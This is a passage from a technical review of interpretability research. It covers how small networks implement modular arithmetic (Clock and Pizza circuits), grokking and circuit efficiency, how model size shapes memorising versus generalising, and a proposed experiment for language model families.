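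This does not work directly for a modulus of 59, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks instead use overlapping groups of candidate answers. A neuron responds most to sums near one point on its circle, so it favours a group of neighbouring answers. The numbers are in a different order around the circle at another frequency, so a neuron of that frequency favours a different group. The right answer is the one that neurons of all frequencies favour.

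This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If the frequencies are random, a network with modulus $n$ will separate the right answer from all others with probability at least $\rho$ if the number of frequencies $m$ satisfies

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

where $\delta m$ is the required gap in score. For $n = 59$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, four frequencies are enough. For a modulus 100 times larger, eight are. When the researchers trained networks with many different moduli, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

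They also tested the account inside the networks. In transformers and plain MLP networks with one to four layers, simple waves closely fitted the inputs to first-layer neurons. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves left accuracy at 100% across a wide range of training conditions. In transformers, the later layers also required waves that depend directly on $a + b$.

This is good evidence for a shared strategy, but it does not contradict the distinction between Clock and Pizza. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a standard method for searching a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures. They accept that very different Clock or Pizza circuits could carry out the same strategy.

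Their results also show a change with depth that the shared strategy does not explain. Plain MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable number vectors learned every available frequency, which would be 29 for a modulus of 59. With another layer or trainable vectors, they learned far fewer, and the researchers do not know why.

### The shape of the representations

Some of the same researchers later made the stronger claim that networks with constant attention and networks with learned attention use equivalent representations, and that the Clock circuit does not arise naturally (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, 2025).

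They looked at the inputs to all first-layer neurons that share a frequency. Each neuron's input is roughly

$$\cos(wa + \phi_L) + \cos(wb + \phi_R)$$

where $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are fixed shifts. The shape formed by all pairs of numbers depends on these shifts. If they are equal in every neuron, the pairs fill a flat disc, as Pizza's midpoints do. If they are unrelated, the pairs lie on a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut. The Clock algorithm would produce a circle, because it keeps only the angle of the sum, and the researchers proved that neurons of this form cannot produce one.

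They trained 703 networks of each of four designs to see which shapes occur:

| Design | How it combines the two number vectors | Usual first-layer shape |
|---|---|---|
| MLP-Add | Adds them | Disc |
| Constant attention | Adds them with fixed weights | Disc |
| Learned attention | Adds them with weights that depend on the input | Disc |
| MLP-Concat | Places them side by side | Torus |

The shifts in networks with constant and with learned attention had very similar distributions, 0.03 apart on a standard measure, while both were 0.17 to 0.20 from MLP-Concat's. The researchers also plotted a group of neurons from each of two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, a Clock and a Pizza. In each group, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation and formed a disc.

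MLP-Concat also makes the earlier measures harder to interpret. It has no attention, yet its high distance irrelevance and low gradient symmetricity make it look like Clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 in networks trained with a modulus of 31, whatever the learning rule. These scores do not match those of the simple Pizza form, but they do not establish that the networks use Clock's steps.

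The claim that the two kinds of attention lead to the same algorithm is too strong. Gradient symmetricity differed a lot between them, with a distance of 0.78 on the same measure. Some first-layer neurons in networks with learned attention also had a term that depends directly on $a + b$, which the researchers attribute to attention acting as a weak nonlinear step. Their proof leaves this term out, so it cannot show that the term is unimportant. A component can account for little of the variation and still affect the answer. Removing the term and testing the network's accuracy would show how much it matters.

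### How the answer depends on the description

Whether these networks use one algorithm or two depends on how finely one describes them, as it did for Sun and Toneva's networks that sort upwards or downwards. For networks with constant and with learned attention, the results so far suggest the following:

| Description | Same or different? |
|---|---|
| Answers | The same |
| Overall strategy of combining several frequencies | The same |
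| Shape of the first-layer representation | Mostly the same |
| Steps that combine the two numbers | Partly different, since only learned attention can multiply |
| Response to small changes in each number | Clearly different in many networks |

Networks with learned attention seem to add the number vectors much as the others do, but also to use some multiplication, so the balance between the two operations seems to shift rather than one replacing the other. Zhong and colleagues likewise suggested that some networks are hybrids, using Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

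The overall strategy is enough to know whether a network can add, but the finer description still has practical uses. For example, predicting which sums will fail after part of the network is damaged requires knowing how much each answer depends on the difference between the two numbers.

### From small transformers to language models

Sun and Toneva built their networks by hand, but these experiments show that ordinary training can produce equally accurate networks with measurably different computations. They also show that a network's width can affect which computation it learns.

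The results from small transformers do not show how often language models carry out the same task by different mechanisms. Each small transformer learned one task, while a language model uses the same components for many. The clearest difference between the Clock and Pizza algorithms also came from changing the attention rate, which normally stays the same within a model family. Networks can also differ in whether they learn a general method or memorise sums.

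Testing for a known algorithm is also harder in a language model. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 predicted sequences generated by a hidden random process. Probes for a candidate algorithm worked well, but patching the activations did not have the effect expected from that algorithm, so the probes had not identified the steps the model used.

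Circles do occur in at least one language model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model computes the sum on several circles at once, and neurons with the same period work together on each circle. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), which discusses this result, gives the periods as 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

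Those periods suit decimal numbers rather than a cycle of 12 months. Llama uses the same decimal addition for months, weekdays and hours, presumably because it has to add ordinary numbers anyway. A small transformer trained only on months would not need to learn this method, so researchers who looked in Llama only for the small network's circles could have missed it.

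## Why capacity might decide which circuit wins

Competition between circuits during training could be one reason a mechanism changes with scale. A network can often fit its training data with more than one circuit, and these circuits differ in how quickly the network learns them and how much of its capacity they use. If model size affects either of these, a small and a large model could fit the same data equally well with different circuits.

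Experiments on small transformers support part of this hypothesis. Size affects whether a network memorises its training examples or learns a general rule, but the direction of the effect differs between studies. Most of these studies infer the circuit from accuracy and timing, without looking inside the network.

### Grokking

*Grokking* is a long delay between memorising and generalising. A network gets its training examples right early on, but learns to handle new ones only after much more training on the same data.

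Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, reproduced a typical case with a one-layer transformer trained on 2,000 modular addition sums. The network memorised the sums within about 500 steps but needed about 3,500 to get new sums right. Training accuracy was perfect between those two points, so it could not be used to detect the change.

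### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the delay to *weight decay*, a common penalty on large weights. A network trained with weight decay minimises

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{data}}$ is the prediction error, $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty and $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the *parameter norm*, the overall size of the weights. Larger weights can make right answers more confident, which lowers the first term but raises the second.

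A circuit is more *efficient* if it produces larger logits from the same parameter norm. When two circuits both get every training example right, training can still reduce the loss $L$ by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other. Grokking occurs if the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. The network memorises first, then gradually shifts towards the general circuit.

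The amount of data matters because a memorising circuit has to store every new example, while a general circuit already handles it. Suppose the general circuit needs a norm of 30 to give right answers a logit of 10, however many examples there are, and a memorising circuit needs 20 for 500 examples and 40 for 2,000. Weight decay then favours memorising with 500 examples and the general circuit with 2,000. The dataset size at which the two are equally efficient is called the *critical dataset size*.

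Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise. They trained others on large datasets and checked that the wave patterns of the known general algorithm accounted for over 95% of the size of their logits. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logit, but the general ones did not.

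The theory also predicted two effects that the researchers had not seen reported before. In *ungrokking*, a network that has learned the general rule goes back to memorising when training continues on much less of the data. This happened at a sharp threshold that was the same for every strength of weight decay. In *semi-grokking*, a network trained near the critical size ends up using a mixture of circuits and generalises only partly. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did this, including one that reached 83% accuracy on new sums.

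Circuit efficiency varied considerably between random seeds, so near the critical size the seed could determine which circuit dominates. The theory is also incomplete, because grokking can occur without weight decay. The researchers suspect that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to that of weight decay, but weaker.

### Adding model size

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, repeated the addition task with one-layer transformers of different widths, using 11 random seeds for each combination of width and dataset size. A network with 64 numbers per token generalised almost perfectly after training on 3,000 sums, while one with 32 needed 4,000, so the smaller model had a larger critical dataset size.

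They also measured how many random labels each network could memorise, and larger networks memorised more. These two limits divide the combinations of model size and data into four regimes:

| Regime | When it occurs | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| Progression | There is too much data to memorise | Memorises part of the data, then partly generalises |
| Ungrokking | It can memorise the data, which is below the critical size | Only memorises |
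| Semi-grokking | It can memorise the data, which is near the critical size | Memorises, then partly generalises |
| Grokking | It can memorise the data, which is above the critical size | Memorises, then generalises |

Here "ungrokking" includes networks that never learned the general rule, a broader use of the word than Varma and colleagues'.

With little data, the effect of size can reverse twice. Using 2,600 training sums, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy on new sums first rose with width, fell to zero at widths of about 24 to 40, then rose again. The smallest networks could not memorise all the training sums, so they reduced their error by learning part of the rule, whereas mid-sized networks had enough capacity to memorise them all and did so. With 4,000 sums or more, accuracy rose with width throughout. A comparison of just two sizes could therefore suggest that accuracy rises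 or falls with size, depending on the sizes chosen and the amount of data.

The researchers used the same idea to explain *emergent abilities*, which are absent in small models and present in large ones. They mixed 3,000 addition sums with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction problems that had random answers. With the subtraction problems included, a network had to be about 1,570 times larger to generalise on addition. They suggest that the random answers use up capacity until a network is large enough to have some to spare. When they gave the two tasks separate parameters, smaller networks could generalise on addition.

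The comparison with language models is speculative. Language models memorise many facts while learning general skills, but those facts are far more regular than random answers.

Zhu and colleagues found the opposite effect of size when they trained transformers from scratch to label film reviews as positive or negative. They varied the width from 16 to 256 and the number of layers from 2 to 6, and the larger networks needed more reviews to generalise well. To produce grokking, however, the researchers had made the starting weights ten times larger than usual and used weak weight decay. They think their result may not apply to ordinary training, in which larger models usually need less data to reach the same performance.

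### Measuring the time to memorise

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) compared how long a network takes to memorise with how long it takes to generalise. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head on division modulo a prime. For example, 3 divided by 5 is 2 modulo 7, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The main experiment used the ten primes from 97 to 139, with ten random seeds for each combination of prime and model size. The training set contained half of all possible divisions.

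They first trained networks on random labels to measure *capacity*, the amount of information a network can store. It came to about 0.785 bits per parameter.

For the prime 113, there are 113 × 112 = 12,656 possible divisions, and the training set contains half of them, or 6,328. The vocabulary has 115 tokens (the numbers and two symbols), so storing one arbitrary answer takes $\log_2 115 \approx 6.85$ bits. Storing the whole training set takes about 43,300 bits, which matches the capacity of a network with about 55,000 parameters.

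The time to memorise random labels depended mainly on $f$, the share of a network's capacity that the data would fill:

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.07\, e^{11.1 f}$$

The time is in epochs, or passes through the training set. For the data in this example, the formula gives:

| Parameters | Share of capacity filled | Time to memorise |
|---|---|---|
| 110,000 | 50% | About 3,100 epochs |
| 220,000 | 25% | About 190 epochs |
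| 550,000 | 10% | About 37 epochs |

Doubling the network from 110,000 to 220,000 parameters made memorising about 16 times faster. Larger networks also generalised faster, but doubling the number of parameters only roughly halved the time this took.

### Small models that generalise at once

Song and Ye saw three regimes as they increased the size of the network. The smallest networks failed on both training and new divisions. Medium-sized ones learned both together. Larger ones memorised the training set first and generalised later, which is called grokking.

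Networks generalised at once even when they had more than enough capacity to memorise the data. For some primes, including 113, the smallest networks that succeeded had slightly less capacity than memorising would require, so they must have found a more compact solution. These results contradict the common picture in which small models memorise and larger ones learn the general rule.

In one run with prime 113 and about 554,000 parameters, accuracy reached 99% at around epoch 55 on the training data and around epoch 95 on new divisions. If training had stopped between those epochs, this network would have done worse on new divisions than a smaller one that had already learned the rule. Two models of different sizes can therefore differ just because one hasn't finished learning the rule.

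Song and Ye's results can be consistent with those of Huang and colleagues. The 6,328 divisions are well above the 3,000 to 4,000 sums that Huang and colleagues' networks needed, and the theory predicts that networks of both sizes will eventually generalise with that much data. Size then affects the order of learning more than the final result. This comparison is rough because the tasks and networks were different.

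For each prime, Song and Ye compared the size at which memorising became faster than generalising with the size at which all ten runs began to grok. The two sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988 across the ten primes, but grokking typically began at a size about 32% smaller than predicted. The test is not fully independent, because they used the same accuracy curves to measure both the time to generalise and the delay.

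The boundary between the last two regimes is also uncertain. At prime 113, all ten runs with about 138,000 parameters had a delay, but the shortest delay was two epochs. Song and Ye's fitted formulas imply that a network of this size would take about 1,000 epochs to memorise the same amount of random data and about 190 to generalise. Such a short delay is weak evidence that the network memorised first.

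There may also be an error in the other direction, because Song and Ye measured training accuracy with *dropout* on, which randomly disables parts of the network and tends to lower the score. When they measured the time to memorise random labels with dropout off, it was 2 to 14 times shorter, and the difference was largest in narrow networks. Some small networks that seemed to generalise at once may therefore have memorised their training set slightly before they generalised.

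### When no size groks consistently

A larger prime provides more training examples, which makes memorising slower. In Song and Ye's fits, it also makes generalising slightly faster. From these trends, they predicted that beyond a prime of about 168 (uncertainty range 149 to 193), no network of any size would grok in all ten runs.

The prediction was approximately right. The researchers found no size that grokked consistently at 193, 197 or 199, but there were exceptions to the predicted limit at 173, 181 and 191. Grokking had become inconsistent but had not disappeared, since 30 of 190 runs at 199 still had a delay. The prediction also required extrapolation. The fitted curves for memorising time and generalising time cross for the last time when the data fill about 7% of a network's capacity, but the researchers had fitted the memorising curve only to cases above 22%.

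### Memorised tasks and general methods

The same competition can occur in in-context learning. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to fit lines to the examples in a prompt. Unlike Akyürek and colleagues, who used new weights for every prompt, they reused a fixed set of tasks, each with its own weights. A network could memorise the tasks and identify which one a prompt resembled, or it could learn ridge regression, which also works for new tasks.

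Suppose training included only two tasks, $y = x$ and $y = 2x$, and a prompt gives the points (1, 2) and (2, 3). The best memorising method averages the two slopes, weighting each by how well it fits the points. With the noise level used in the study, this gives a slope of 1.88. Ridge regression, the general method, gives 1.52. If the points came from a new task with a slope of 1.5, ridge regression is much closer.

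The transformers moved from the first method to the second as the number of training tasks increased. The researchers defined the threshold as the number of tasks above which more training makes a network more like ridge regression instead of less:

| Transformer | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 4 layers, width 64 | 2,048 to 4,096 tasks |
| 8 layers, width 128 | 16,384 to 32,768 tasks |

With about 8,000 tasks, further training would therefore move the small transformer towards the general method and the larger one towards memorising. Making the small transformer wider or deeper raised its threshold, but widening the larger one had no effect, so extra capacity seems to raise the threshold only up to a certain size.

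Below the threshold, the small transformers first became more like ridge regression and then moved back towards memorising, which is the opposite order to grokking. Stronger weight decay also lowered the threshold, whereas in Varma and colleagues' experiments it did not change the critical size. A likely reason is that memorising and generalising both fit the data perfectly in modular addition, so only their relative weight-decay penalties matter. In the regression experiment, memorising gives a lower training error, and weight decay can outweigh that advantage.

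Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe this trade-off with a formula. They studied regression, classification and a task of estimating the mix of balls in an urn. After an amount of training $N$, the log-odds that a network behaves as if it had memorised the tasks are

$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

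where $\Delta L$ is how much memorising reduces the training error, and $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the memorising and general methods. The researchers estimated complexity from the compressed size of the code and data each method needs. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the formula to the networks' predictions. Early in training, the simpler general method dominates. With more training, the first term grows and can overtake the penalty for complexity.

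Networks with wider MLPs memorised more, which the formula represents with a smaller $\beta$. If the complexities were 1,000 and 100, reducing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.3 would cut the penalty from about 15 to 2.7. The formula predicted the networks' outputs closely, with an average $R^2$ of 0.97 for regression, where 1 is a perfect fit.

The formula treats each prediction as a weighted average of the two methods, which resembles rebalancing. But the researchers fitted it to outputs alone, so it does not show that each network contains two separate mechanisms.

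### The effect of size has no single direction

These studies found different effects of making a network larger:

| Study | Task | Effect of a larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Modular addition | Generalises with fewer examples |
| Zhu and colleagues | Film reviews | Needs more examples to generalise |
| Song and Ye | Modular division | Is more likely to memorise first, until the prime is too large |
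| Raventós and colleagues | Regression in the prompt | Needs more training tasks to generalise, up to a point |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Three tasks in the prompt | Memorises more |

Capacity can therefore affect which solution a network learns, but model size alone is not enough to predict it. The result also depends on the data, the length of training and whether both solutions fit the data equally well.

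The closest evidence from a language model family is about timing. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes further training of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The larger models predicted unseen text better at first, but their predictions worsened faster with prolonged training. The study attributes this faster decline to their greater capacity to memorise. The decline is the reverse of grokking, and the study did not look for the circuits involved.

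### What accuracy leaves open

Most of these experiments identify the winning circuit by testing the network on new inputs. This can distinguish a memorising circuit, which fails on new inputs, from a general one, but it can't distinguish two general circuits that give the same answers, such as Clock and Pizza. Competition might explain such cases too, but almost all the evidence comes from cases where the circuits behave differently.

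Varma and colleagues checked for the general algorithm inside their networks, but they did not compare model sizes. Song and Ye ran one test on components, in which they removed the four to nine strongest frequencies from the output weights of ten trained networks. Median accuracy fell from 99.5% to 53.4%, while removing the same number of other frequencies made almost no difference. All ten networks had the same width, so this test cannot show whether the circuit changes with size.

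Unlike these networks, language models see much of their training text only once or a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorise everything first. As Varma and colleagues point out, they also need many circuits for different aspects of language, and these circuits vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. As a result, the switch from one circuit to another may be gradual.

Other explanations do not require circuits to compete. A larger model may have room for more features, as Shi and colleagues proposed to explain results with swapped labels. Some induction heads become function vector heads during training, which looks like a quickly learned circuit being replaced by one learned more slowly, but Yin and Steinhardt did not measure how much capacity either circuit uses.

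### A test in a language model family

A direct test would add a task with two known solutions to the training text of a language model family. For example, the text could pair invented words with codes that follow a rule based on the words' letters. A model could memorise the codes or learn the rule, and either would give the right answer for words in the training text. Researchers could then proceed as follows:

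1. Train several sizes with several random seeds each, and repeat the words often enough that every model gets their codes right.
2. Find the circuits for memorising and for the rule, and use ablation to measure how much each contributes at every size and throughout training.
3. Train separate models in which only one solution is possible, using random codes for memorising and a constant supply of new words for the rule. Measure how long each solution takes to learn and how large a parameter norm it needs.
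4. Use these measurements to predict the size at which one circuit overtakes the other, before examining the original models.
5. Add more words, which makes memorising more costly but leaves the rule unchanged, and check whether the switch moves to the predicted size.

If the small models memorised and the large ones used the rule, another experiment could test whether competition between the circuits or a lack of ability was the cause. Researchers could teach a small model the rule by always giving it new words, then continue training it on the original, repeated words. If competition were the cause, the model should gradually shift to memorising, as in ungrokking. If it kept using the rule, the small models would be able to run that circuit but unlikely to discover it on their own.
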